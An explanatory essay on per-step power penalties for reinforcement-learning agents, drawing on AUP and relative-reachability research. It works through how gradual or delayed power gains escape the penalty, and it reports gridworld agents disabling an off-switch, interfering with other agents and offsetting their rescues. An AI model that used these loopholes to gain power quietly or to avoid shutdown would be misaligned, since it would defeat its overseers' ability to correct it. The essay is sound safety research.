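# Gradual and delayed power gains under per-step power penalties

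## Why power penalties are charged step by step

A per-step power penalty reduces an AI agent's reward at every step in proportion to how much its latest action changed its power, meaning how well it could achieve goals from its present position. The practice grew out of experiments in small simulated worlds in 2018 and 2019. Designers want such a penalty because they rarely manage to write down exactly what they want an agent to do. An agent with a slightly wrong goal does limited harm while people can still correct it or switch it off, but it could do far more once it has enough resources and options to stop them. Designers hope the penalty keeps the agent correctable whatever its goal turns out to be. However, an agent might still become very powerful through many small steps, or through one action whose effect arrives late.

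### Reward, value and power

The setting is reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers model the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state (the position of every object, including the agent). The agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state, and receives a reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

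The *optimal value* of a state, for a given reward function, is the total discounted reward the agent would expect to earn by acting perfectly from that state on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that can earn 1 at every step forever has an optimal value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Optimal value is also called *attainable utility*, and it measures how well placed the agent is to achieve one particular goal.

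*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Having money gives a person more power, for example, and being in restraints leaves them with little. The paper's measure averages optimal value over many randomly drawn reward functions, leaves out the reward of the agent's current state, and rescales the result to a per-step figure. Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state has power 1/2, the average of a single draw, while an agent that can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

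They also proved a limit on how much one reversible move can change power. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the agent can step back and forth between two states with certainty, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.996, that is 0.004, so an agent using only reversible moves would need at least 42 small changes to raise its power from 1/2 to 2/3.

### What the penalty compares

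An agent under a penalty maximizes its task reward minus λ times the penalty, where λ is the penalty strength. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, DeepMind, 2018, revised 2019) gives two examples of why this trade-off is useful. An agent in a hurry to cross a room can walk around a vase by taking a few extra steps, and the penalty for breaking the vase should outweigh the benefit of saving those steps. An agent whose task is to make an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible actions would forbid breaking the eggs as well as the vase.

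The same authors split any such penalty into two design choices, a *baseline*, which is the state that the present state is compared with, and a *deviation measure*, which turns the difference into a number. They wanted to prevent side effects such as broken vases rather than limit power, and their own deviation measure, relative reachability, measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach each possible state of the world. In its standard form it counts only losses of reachability. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure that comes closer to power. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), takes a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals the agent never has to pursue, and penalizes gains and losses equally in the agent's optimal value for each of them.

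Even when the aim is to prevent damage, there is a reason to penalize gains in power as well as losses, which is that an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown without penalty. An agent that hides when it is about to be switched off ends up better able to pursue every goal than if it had stayed put, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Krakovna and colleagues saw something similar when they let an agent disable its off-switch. With a baseline of inaction, the variants penalized only for losses disabled the switch, and the variants penalized for any change did not.

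That leaves the baseline, and here both papers lean on a *no-op*, a designated "do nothing" action. For Krakovna and colleagues it has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Suppose the agent has just taken its tenth action. There are three natural states to compare the present one with:

- Under the *starting state baseline*, it is the state in which the agent began.
- Under the *inaction baseline*, it is the state the world would be in after ten no-ops, had the agent done nothing since the start.
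- Under the *stepwise inaction baseline*, it is the state that would have followed from the agent's nine real actions and then one no-op.

The starting state is the simplest baseline for the penalty, but it causes problems when something other than the agent changes the world. Turner and his co-authors mention the hands of a clock. An agent penalized for every difference from the starting state would be penalized when the hands move, even though it didn't move them.

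### The sushi belt and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in gridworlds, small worlds of squares in which the agent moves one square at a time. Their agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run value of every action in every state and updates it with experience. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes. The rate of random exploration fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 9,000, and in the last 1,000 the agent always chose the action its table rated highest. The results are averages over 20 random seeds. The researchers scored the agent with a performance function that it never saw, which represented what the designers wanted. They rescaled the scores so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. For each penalty they tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 (they write β where others write λ) and kept the one that performed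 best, so a penalty that scored 0 had failed at every strength they tried.

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry human, who eats it if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8, since it mostly had no reason to touch the dish. With the starting state baseline, it took the dish off the belt and scored 0, whether the measure was relative reachability or attainable utility.

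Once the human has eaten the dish, no action can bring it back, so every state that contains it is unreachable. Measured against the starting state, this counts as a loss, so the agent is penalized unless it stops the human from eating. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *interference*. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, did not produce interference, but only because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices. Penalties with the inaction baseline and the stepwise baseline both scored near 1, because the human also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing, so the agent is not penalized for it.

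In the vase world, the inaction baseline had a different fault. A vase rides a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps, with no penalty for moving. An agent without a power penalty scored 0.98. An agent with the inaction baseline and discounted reachability measures, which count a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, scored 0. It took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on, and the vase broke.

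Suppose the agent is penalized 1 for each step on which the vase's state differs from what it would be had the agent done nothing. The agent rescues the vase at step 2. If it leaves the vase safe, the difference lasts from step 2 to step 20, and the penalty totals 19. If it puts the vase back at once and the vase breaks at step 6, the difference ends there, and the penalty totals 4. The agent keeps its reward of 50 either way, so undoing the rescue leaves it 15 better off. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. A robot that builds a car and then takes it apart would also be offsetting.

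Under the stepwise baseline, the agent can't reduce its penalty by putting the vase back. It receives one penalty for lifting the vase off, at the same step on which it earns the reward. On the next step, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so leaving it alone incurs no penalty and putting it back would incur a new one. Every penalty method tested with this baseline performed well in the vase world.

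Some inaction-baseline variants avoided offsetting. These variants penalized only losses of reachability, and they treated a state as reachable however many steps it took. The agent was not penalized for lifting the vase, because it could always put it back, so it had nothing to undo. A power penalty can't avoid offsetting this way, because many gains in power are reversible and AUP deliberately penalizes increases. Every inaction-baseline penalty that covered both gains and losses produced offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes needs the stepwise baseline.

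The result looks a little stronger than it should because meddling was easy in both worlds. Interfering took the agent no extra steps on the sushi belt, and it lost nothing by offsetting in the vase world, so even the weakest penalty was enough to cause these behaviors. Where meddling takes effort, a mild penalty with a bad baseline might do no harm, but designers who want a penalty to work against a capable agent will not want to rely on that effort to deter it.

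Turner and his co-authors ran their own comparison, with different worlds and a different kind of agent (most planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world). Their starting-state variant blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone, and their inaction variant rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt. The stepwise version with absolute changes passed all five of their tests. The replication is decent for toy experiments. According to *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post on DeepMind's safety blog, the two groups implemented their studies separately and got similar results, apart from one disagreement about the starting state baseline in the off-switch world.

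### What stepwise charging costs

Besides encouraging good behaviour, the stepwise baseline is practical. It depends only on the previous state, not on everything since the start, which suits standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and an agent that does nothing is never penalised. But Krakovna and colleagues point out a weakness. On a winding road, a self-driving car that does nothing for a moment will crash. If the penalty compares the car's actions with doing nothing, the car is not penalised for spilling coffee over the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better default, such as "follow the road", is hard to define without knowing the task.

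The problem persists in recent work. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI system, and its baseline is the person acting without the system. It holds that baseline fixed while acknowledging that people's unaided competence decays with disuse. Comparison with inaction is nonetheless still the usual approach to side effects, according to the field survey in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). The approach has also spread beyond value functions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, compare each action with a conservative default using scores from a group of overseers.

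The evidence for the stepwise baseline still comes mostly from those gridworlds. All the results above date from well before 2025 and come from worlds of a few dozen squares, where agents could use a perfect simulator to see what would have happened if they had done nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. These are still toy worlds, though, and the test was about side effects. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) writes that he does not present an approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

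### Small gains and late gains

The stepwise baseline compares each step with the previous one, so it treats whatever the agent has already gained as the normal state of the world. This stops the agent from smashing the vase, but it also means that power the agent has already gained counts as normal.

Small gains in power may accumulate without anyone noticing. For example, an office assistant might ask for one more permission every month: the shared calendar in January, the manager's mailbox in February, the supplier accounts in March. A manager who considers only the difference each request makes will find each one harmless, even if together they give the assistant control of the office. A per-step penalty charges something for every gain, but whether twelve small charges add up to as much as one large one depends on details such as scaling (the 2019 AUP penalty divides each charge by what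 the agent could attain anyway).

A per-step penalty may also miss delayed gains in power. For example, a bookkeeper posts a form that will make her a signatory on the company's account, and the bank takes three weeks to process it. On the day she posts it, she cannot move any more money than the day before. On the day the change takes effect, she does nothing, so she receives no penalty. Inaction rollouts partly fix this by simulating the world forward from both the state after she acts and the state after she does nothing, then comparing the results. Even without rollouts, a penalty based on optimal value would include some of the gain on the day she posts the form, because optimal value accounts for the future. But she could have posted the form the next day instead, so compared with one idle day, posting it brings her gain forward by only a day.

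## A gain split into many small steps under the 2019 penalty

Whether many small charges add up to one large one depends on the formula. Turner and colleagues wrote theirs in terms of *Q-values*. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's attainable utility for a given goal if its next action, in state s, has to be a. With a free choice of action, attainable utility is written V(s) and equals the Q-value of the best action. With ∅ for the no-op and n auxiliary goals, the penalty is:

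PENALTY(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

Each term is the absolute difference between how well the agent could do at one auxiliary goal if it acts now and how well it could do if it waits one step, assuming perfect play afterwards in both cases. Because the difference is absolute, gains are penalized as much as losses.

A designer can multiply every auxiliary reward by ten without changing the best way to pursue any of them, but the penalty would become ten times as large. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues divide by everything the agent could attain if it waited:

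SCALE(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximizes:

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the task reward, and λ loosely expresses how much the designers suspect R is wrong. A scaled penalty of 0.01 means that the changes, summed over all the auxiliary goals, equal 1% of what the agent could attain by waiting. Turner kept the same formula in his thesis.

In the experiments, λ was 0.67 and γ was 0.996. The agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state, though five goals were enough. Reaching the goal square ended the episode, after which the agent could attain nothing for any auxiliary goal. The penalty therefore equalled the scale, so the scaled penalty was exactly 1 before multiplication by λ. The reward for reaching the goal was also 1, which left the agent with 1 − λ, and it never went to the goal when λ was above 1.

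The 2019 penalty uses random goals to measure power. In his post *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner notes that the expected penalty, before scaling, is at least as large as the expected change in the agent's power compared with inaction, because the average size of a set of changes can't be smaller than the size of their average. The average size can be much larger, though, so the penalty can be large even when power barely changes.

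The examples that follow apply these definitions to new cases, and the arithmetic is not from Turner and colleagues.

### A prize ten steps away

Suppose the world changes only when the agent changes it, and the only auxiliary goal is to stand on a certain square. Standing there gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, which with γ = 0.99 is worth a discounted total of 100 from the moment of arrival. The agent starts ten steps away and walks there.

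The agent's attainable utility is 100 × γᵏ when it is k steps away. With γ = 0.99, it starts at 90.4, rises to 91.4 after the first step and reaches 100 after the tenth. The ten increases add up to 9.6.

The penalty for each step is γ times the rise in V, so it is slightly smaller than the rise. Waiting one step in this environment leaves the agent in the same state, so Q(s, ∅) = γV(s). Moving to a new state s′ gives γV(s′), and the difference is γ(V(s′) − V(s)). The table shows the penalties before scaling.

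| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility at the start | 90.4 | 34.9 |
| Attainable utility at the prize | 100 | 100 |
| Total rise | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Total charge before scaling | 9.5 | 58.6 |

The penalties *telescope*, meaning each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the difference between the last value and the first. In an unchanging world and without scaling, the total penalty therefore doesn't depend on how many steps the gain takes. An office assistant that collected twelve permissions one at a time would get the same total penalty as one that collected them all at once. A detour can only increase the total, because the agent is penalized for moving away from the prize and again for coming back.

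The total penalty is very low because the measure counted most of the agent's ability before the agent moved. Attainable utility assumes that the agent acts optimally from now on, so a prize it could walk to is already worth almost as much as a prize in hand. An onlooker would say that the agent gained 100 by getting the prize, but with γ = 0.99 the penalty covers only 9.5 of that, which is the increase from getting closer.

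Suppose reaching the same prize is also the agent's task. The agent discounts future charges just as it discounts future rewards, so each of the ten charges has the same value at the start, about 0.9λ. The charges total about 9λ and the prize is worth 90.4, so it would take a λ above 10 to stop the agent from going for the prize. With γ = 0.9, the charges total 34.9λ and the prize is worth 34.9, so any λ above 1 would be enough.

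When Turner and colleagues tried low discount factors, which this seems to favor, their agents incurred a substantial penalty just for moving about, because each auxiliary value then depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings. In the level where the agent had to get past a crate without wedging it into a corner, the best discount factor γ was about 0.996. Performance fell again as γ approached 1 because the auxiliary values took more experience to learn.

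Adding a second square worth 100, ten steps away in the opposite direction and with its own auxiliary goal, shows where the movement penalty comes from. With γ still at 0.99, walking to the first prize raises the first goal's attainable utility by 9.6 and lowers the second's from 90.4 to 81.8. The absolute changes add up to 18.2, although the average over the two goals rises by less than half a point. With γ = 0.9, the absolute changes for the same walk add up to 87.8. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because acquiring the prize registers as a real gain only if γ is low, but a low γ also penalizes ordinary walking heavily.

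All of this relies on a no-op that leaves the world as it was. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of a world shaped like a branching tree, where every move closes off some branches and the agent must always move forward, so there is no idle action to compare with. If the world changes by itself, as when a vase rides a conveyor belt, the intermediate values no longer cancel, because waiting no longer leaves the agent in the same state.

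### Dividing by current power

Once the scaling is included, splitting a gain into small steps does lower the total penalty. Suppose an offer would multiply everything an agent can attain by a thousand, but lapses if the agent waits. If waiting leaves the agent with 1 and accepting gives it 1,000, the scaled difference is (1,000 − 1)/1, so the penalty for accepting is 999λ.

The agent could instead multiply its prospects by a thousand through a series of small offers, each of which raises them by 1% and lapses if the agent waits. Each acceptance incurs a penalty of 0.01λ. The agent needs 695 acceptances (the last can be smaller), and the penalties add up to about 6.9λ.

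| Steps | Growth per step | Total charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1,000 | 999λ |
| 3 | × 10 | 27λ |
| 10 | about × 2 | 9.95λ |
| 695 | 1% | 6.94λ |
| 6,912 | 0.1% | 6.91λ |

The totals approach 6.91 because that is the natural logarithm of 1,000. In units of λ, the penalty for a small step is its size divided by the agent's current power. Adding up such steps from 1 to 1,000 gives the logarithm of the ratio between final and initial power. If the steps are small enough, each further thousandfold gain adds the same 6.9λ, so a millionfold gain incurs 13.8λ in total. The penalty for a 1% increase at the end is no larger than for one at the start, even though the increase may be a thousand times as large in absolute terms.

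The 999λ penalty on the first line is rarer than it looks. In an unchanging world where no reward is negative, the penalty for an action that only brings gains can't exceed λ × (1/γ − 1). If one move would take the agent to a state worth V′, its current state is already worth at least γ × V′, because it could wait a step and then make the same move, losing only the one step of delay.

With Turner and colleagues' settings, that ceiling is about 0.0027 per step. Their episodes lasted at most 20 steps, so in a level where nothing moved by itself, the total penalty for gains was at most about 0.05 per episode, against a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. A loss can remove everything in one step and incur the full penalty of 0.67. The formula penalizes gains and losses of the same size equally, but in such a level the largest possible loss in one step incurs about 250 times the penalty of the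 largest possible gain.

A thousandfold jump in a single step requires an opportunity that would be lost by waiting, such as a sealed bid with a deadline, but gradual growth does not. With γ = 0.99, an agent that starts 688 steps from the prize has an attainable utility of about 0.1. As it walks to the prize, its attainable utility rises by just over 1% per step until it reaches 100, and the scaled penalties again add up to about 6.9λ. The penalty is therefore heaviest on sudden opportunities and lightest on gradual gains.

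Bounded rewards limit how far this can go. If every auxiliary reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.996, attainable utility can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. An agent stuck forever in one state would average about 125 over random goals. That leaves room to double and no more, and doubling costs about λ in a single jump and about 0.69λ in very small steps. The saving from splitting shrinks from a factor of more than a hundred to less than a third. (The exception is an agent that would be switched off if it waited. Waiting leaves it almost nothing, so the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can be enormous.)

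I don't find the bound very reassuring, though, because it limits the measure and not power in the ordinary sense. Someone who can already afford any meal in town would eat no better as a billionaire. If all the auxiliary goals are like eating well, the agent reaches the maximum early, and any power it gains afterwards adds almost nothing to its penalty.

The division also makes the charge depend on an arbitrary choice. If the designers add 1 to the auxiliary reward in every state, the best way to pursue the goal doesn't change, but with γ = 0.99 the agent's attainable utility rises by 100 everywhere. On the first step towards the prize, the denominator goes from 89.5 to 189.5 and the scaled charge falls from 1.01% to 0.48%. Turner and colleagues prove that this kind of change does not affect their reward when the denominator is the penalty for some mild action. They offer that as an alternative,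 but their experiments used the total. Turner replaced the denominator in a 2020 revision.

### A cap on each step

Designers who mainly fear sudden leaps could forbid them instead of penalizing them, for example by banning any action that raises the agent's measured power by more than some small amount ε. This would rule out the thousandfold offer however large the reward, which no finite λ can guarantee.

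A cap of ε per step allows a gain of T × ε over T steps, and T can be very large. If power is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and an agent acts once a second, it takes 86,400 steps a day, so a cap of 0.00001 per step allows a rise of 0.86 in a day. If the cap is a percentage of current power, the gains compound, and a cap of 1% per step allows a thousandfold gain in under twelve minutes.

Tightening the cap doesn't solve this. Limiting the agent to a total rise of 0.1 over a year of one-second steps would require an ε of about three billionths, which would rule out many harmless actions along with the dangerous ones. The right cap also depends on the length of a step, since an agent that acts twice as often needs half the cap. By contrast, the telescoping sum for the ten-step walk hardly depends on step length.

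Unlike a cap, a summed penalty applies to every gain in power, however small, so an agent with no use for extra power has a reason not to acquire it. But the sum doesn't limit the total gain. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step from its task, and the work happens to increase its power by 1% each time. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.0067 per step, about 1/150 of the task reward. The formula doesn't depend on the running total, so this ratio is the same at the six-hundredth step as at the first, and the agent will keep gaining power for as long as the work lasts.

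The size of the penalty also depends on who sets λ. In the AXRP interview, Turner imagined a knob for how much impact an AI system may have. He expected competition to push firms to turn it up a little more each time, until someone turned it too far. This was one reason he had become less hopeful about using such penalties on very advanced systems.

### An agent that foresees everything

A more basic objection is that an agent with perfect foresight never gains power at all. Rohin Shah, a co-author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made it in the Alignment Newsletter in March 2020 and in a longer comment linked there. He was responding to Turner's essay series *Reframing Impact*, which treats an event as having impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want. Shah pointed out that, on this definition, impact occurs only when beliefs change. An optimal agent in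 a world without chance knows everything that will happen from the start, so its beliefs never change and there is nothing to penalize.

The ten-step walk shows what he means. With γ = 0.99, the agent's prospects are worth 90.4 at the start. After five steps they are worth 95.1, which is still 90.4 when discounted back to the start. The agent always expected to get the prize, so it is exactly as well off as it expected to be. Turner agreed and added that introducing chance doesn't help, because an optimal agent's prospects still don't change on average. One could say that the agent always had the power and onlookers only come to realize it. Turner wrote that this made him more pessimistic about finding a clean formal version of "don't gain power".

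The 2019 penalty for the walk is 9.5 before scaling, not zero. The penalty escapes the objection in two ways, and Shah criticizes both. First, it measures the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't pursuing. Shah calls these a proxy that an agent could game, for example by arranging to be unable to pursue those goals while remaining able to pursue its own. Second, it compares acting with idling, which amounts to measuring power against a "dumber" set of beliefs than the agent has. Shah argues that this comparison makes no use of the AI's own understanding of the world.

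The auxiliary goals seem to handle losses well. An agent that smashes a vase can no longer do anything that needs the vase, whether or not it foresaw the smash. The auxiliary goals help much less with gains. The ceiling of 1/γ − 1 roughly quantifies Shah's objection. In a still world, a perfect planner could always have made the move later, so the comparison with idling captures one step of delay and misses the acquisition itself.

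Turner replied that the objection applies to the formal definition, not to the idea. In his view, people judge power by the opportunities that someone of roughly human ability could notice and use, so an agent that comes into a great deal of money has gained power even if it expected the money. He asked whether reliably penalizing gains in power as people perceive them would solve the problem. Shah answered that one could ask the same about "be nice" or "do what I mean", though he granted that power might be easier than niceness to define without reference to humans. Turner later clarified that he had been defending only the concept, and that a correct concept was only mild evidence that an implementation would work on a superintelligent agent. According to the newsletter, he valued the research more for clearing up confusion than as a solution to alignment, though he was more optimistic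 about the implementation than Shah.

Measuring power with a weaker planner can bring the measure closer to Turner's informal notion. Suppose the planner looks only three steps ahead. On the ten-step walk, the agent's measured power is 0 until the prize is three steps away, then 97, and then 100 on arrival. The increases now add up to the full 100, as the onlooker would say they should, and 97 of it comes in a single step. But a capable agent could take up positions four steps away from any number of prizes without raising its measured power.

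## A vase on a conveyor belt: delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Comparing each action with a no-op works best when actions take effect at once. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and two steps later the vase reaches the end and breaks. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is intact, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The agent then does nothing for two steps, so it gets no penalty, and by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline.

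Attainable utility doesn't solve this, even though it accounts for future rewards. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, so that with γ = 0.99 an intact vase is worth 100. Attainable utility assumes the agent will act optimally from now on, and an optimal agent would lift the vase off the belt in time, so the goal is still worth 100 while the vase moves towards the edge. When the last chance to save the vase passes, the value falls to 0. It also falls to 0 in the baseline, where the agent does nothing, because the agent actually did nothing at that step. The total penalty for destroying the vase is therefore zero.

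Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use a vase dropped from a high-rise building instead. Attainable utility works better in this case because nobody can catch the vase, so a goal that needs it loses most of its value as soon as the agent lets go. The belt is harder because the agent could still prevent the damage but doesn't.

### Simulating a stretch of inaction

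The usual remedy is the inaction rollout, in which the designers simulate doing nothing from two states, the one after the agent's action and the one after a no-op. The vase breaks after two steps in the first simulation but stays where it was in the second. The penalty depends on how the simulations differ, including at future steps.

Krakovna and colleagues combine all the moments of a simulation into one number, the *rollout value*:

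RV(s) = (1 − γ) × [V(s) + γ V(s after 1 no-op) + γ² V(s after 2 no-ops) + …]

V is the attainable utility for one goal. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so RV is a weighted average of the agent's attainable utility now and at every later step if it does nothing. If the state doesn't change while the agent does nothing, RV equals V. The penalty for an action is the difference between the rollout values of the two states, averaged over the goals.

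With γ = 0.99 and the vase on the belt, the value is 100 at the first two steps of the rollout and 0 after that. The first two steps have a combined weight of 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, so the rollout value is about 2, compared with 100 if the agent had done nothing. Using the rollout therefore raises the penalty for putting the vase on the belt from 0 to 98.

Nobody has to simulate infinitely many steps to compute this. If I(s) is the state that follows from s after one no-op, then:

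RV(s) = (1 − γ) V(s) + γ RV(I(s))

An agent that keeps a table of values can fill in RV from this rule just as it fills in V. The paper prints the rule with 1 − γ multiplying both terms, which doesn't match its own definition. With γ = 0.99, the printed version would multiply the weight by about 0.01 for every step of delay, ignoring nearly all delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues used rollouts in all their experiments with the stepwise baseline, but none of their gridworlds rewarded the agent for starting something that would go wrong later, so the experiments didn't test what the rollouts are for.

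The rule also assumes a deterministic world, in which doing nothing in a given state always leads to the same next state. Their off-switch world isn't deterministic, and they have no results there for the stepwise baseline. When outcomes are random, the designers have to decide how to compare the two simulations. Suppose a coin toss that the agent can't influence will leave it with a power of either 50 or 100. If each simulation tosses its own coin, the two will differ by 50 half the time, and the agent incurs a penalty whatever it does. If the designers average over the coin first, both simulations give 75 and there is no penalty. But then an agent with a certain 75 could exchange it for a toss between 50 and 100 without penalty, because the average wouldn't change.

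Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 for using the same coin toss in both simulations. In their example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. Its action should therefore be compared with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average over occasions. In a simulator, a programmer can replay the same random numbers, and the agent's gamble would then incur a penalty of 25 whichever way the coin landed. Krakovna and colleagues write that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

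### An investment that pays off later

The same method applies to gains in power. Suppose an agent can sign a contract in one step, and five steps later the contract puts the agent in a position worth 100 for some auxiliary goal. The offer stays open, and nothing else in the world changes.

Attainable utility already includes the contract's payoff before the agent signs. Signing takes one step and the payoff of 100 arrives five steps later, so with γ = 0.99 attainable utility starts at 100 × 0.99⁶, or 94.15. It rises to 95.10 after signing, then by about 1 per step (96.06, 97.03, 98.01, 99.00) until it reaches 100, a total rise of 5.85. The agent does nothing while it waits, so it incurs no penalty after signing, and the total penalty depends on what the designers compare at the signing step.

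If the designers compare the two states right after the action, the penalty is 95.10 − 94.15, or 0.95. The other 4.90 arrives while the agent is idle and is not penalized. With a three-step rollout, they compare the agent's power if it signs and then waits three steps (98.01) with its power if it doesn't sign and waits the same time (94.15), so the penalty is 3.86. A five-step rollout reaches the payoff, so the penalty is the full 5.85.

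A discounted rollout, like the one Krakovna and colleagues propose, averages over all these moments. The weight that discounts the moments can differ from the discount factor inside the agent's attainable utility, and their paper uses a separate symbol for each. With a weight of 0.9, the penalty is about 4.56. The table gives the figures before scaling and adds a second contract that takes fifty steps to pay off.

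| | Payoff after 5 steps | Payoff after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total rise in attainable utility | 5.85 | 40.10 |
| Charge with no rollout | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Charge with a three-step rollout | 3.86 | 2.46 |
| Charge with a five-step rollout | 5.85 | 3.72 |
| Charge with a discounted rollout, weight 0.9 | 4.56 | 6.60 |
| Charge with a discounted rollout, weight 0.99 | 5.71 | 30.86 |

The five-step rollout covers all of the fast contract and less than a tenth of the slow one. The penalty is therefore smaller for the slow contract, although that contract raises measured power nearly seven times as much. This gives an agent that wants to end up in the same position and can wait a reason to prefer slow arrangements.

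The gap is larger if the designers measure power with the planner from the previous section, which looks only three steps ahead. When the agent signs the five-step contract, the payoff is too far away for the planner to find, so measured power stays at 0 and the penalty without a rollout is 0. Two steps later measured power jumps to 97, but the agent is doing nothing at that point, so it isn't penalized then either. A two-step rollout would have been enough to penalize the full 97 at signing, because the rollout's two steps and the planner's three together reach the payoff.

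### What a window leaves out

The shortfall follows a simple rule. Write Pₖ(s) for the power that the agent would have after k no-ops from state s. With a window of k steps, the charge for going from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁ is:

Pₖ(sₜ₊₁) − Pₖ₊₁(sₜ)

The second term has k + 1 because the baseline is one no-op in place of the action, followed by the k no-ops of the rollout. Adding and subtracting Pₖ(sₜ) splits the charge in two:

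[Pₖ(sₜ₊₁) − Pₖ(sₜ)] − [Pₖ₊₁(sₜ) − Pₖ(sₜ)]

When the charges are added up over a whole run, the first bracket telescopes, leaving the last value minus the first. So for a run of T steps:

total charge = Pₖ(s_T) − Pₖ(s₀) − the sum over all steps of [Pₖ₊₁(sₜ) − Pₖ(sₜ)]

The penalty misses the last sum. The sum's term for each step is the growth that would appear after k + 1 steps of waiting but not after k. Each time the agent takes a step, the end of the window also moves forward by one step, and any growth that enters the window this way counts as something that would have happened anyway.

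In the five-step contract with a three-step window, just after signing the agent would have 99.00 after four more steps of waiting and 98.01 after three, so 0.99 escapes the penalty. One step later, the figures are 100 and 99.00, so another 1.00 escapes. After that, the payoff lies inside the window. The total that escapes is 1.99, the difference between 5.85 and 3.86. A discounted rollout is a weighted average of all the window lengths, so the amount that escapes it is the same weighted average of the amounts that escape each window, here about 1.30.

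Without a rollout, k is 0, and the penalty misses all growth under inaction, meaning every rise in power that would happen at that step even if the agent did nothing. Some of that growth should go unpenalized. If the agent starts out with a share in a business that grows by itself, penalizing the growth would push the agent to damage the business. But the formula doesn't account for who started the growth. Once the agent signs a contract, the payoff is as much a part of the default future as the growth of the original business, so a stepwise penalty can only count the payoff at the step when the agent signs.

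The identity holds for a deterministic world and for charges that keep their sign, so that a loss counts as a negative charge. AUP uses absolute values, which can only make the total larger. But Krakovna and colleagues average over the rollout before taking the absolute value of the difference, which lets an early loss cancel a later gain. Suppose an agent has a position that yields a reward of 1 per step, worth 100. It can put everything into a venture that yields nothing for fifty steps and 1.5 per step from then on, which is worth 150 once it matures. The agent's position is worth 90.75 at first and more than 100 after ten steps of waiting. With a weight of 0.9, the early loss and the later gain almost balance, and the charge for a 50% gain in power is 0.25.

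The forum post *(In)action rollouts* considers a stricter version of the penalty that takes the absolute difference at each moment and then averages. This gives the venture a penalty of about 7.3, still far below 50, because the venture takes so long and later moments have so little weight. Raising the weight to 0.99 helps more than moving the absolute value, bringing the penalty to about 36 even in the original version.

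### Why not use a very long window?

The designers have to make the window long enough to cover the delayed effects they care about, as Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out in their review of the field. Turner and colleagues compared the two simulations at a single later step, which is simple to compute but omits everything after that step. It also omits anything that is over by then, such as a burst of power that the agent uses and loses again on the way. (Another option is to fix one evaluation date for a whole epoch, as a 2018 proposal does.)

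Longer windows need more simulation, but the simulator only has to predict what happens when the agent does nothing. Agents outside gridworlds rarely have even this limited simulator. When Turner and his co-authors moved AUP to the larger Game of Life worlds, they used neither a model nor rollouts, so the largest test of the method gives no evidence about how it handles delayed effects.

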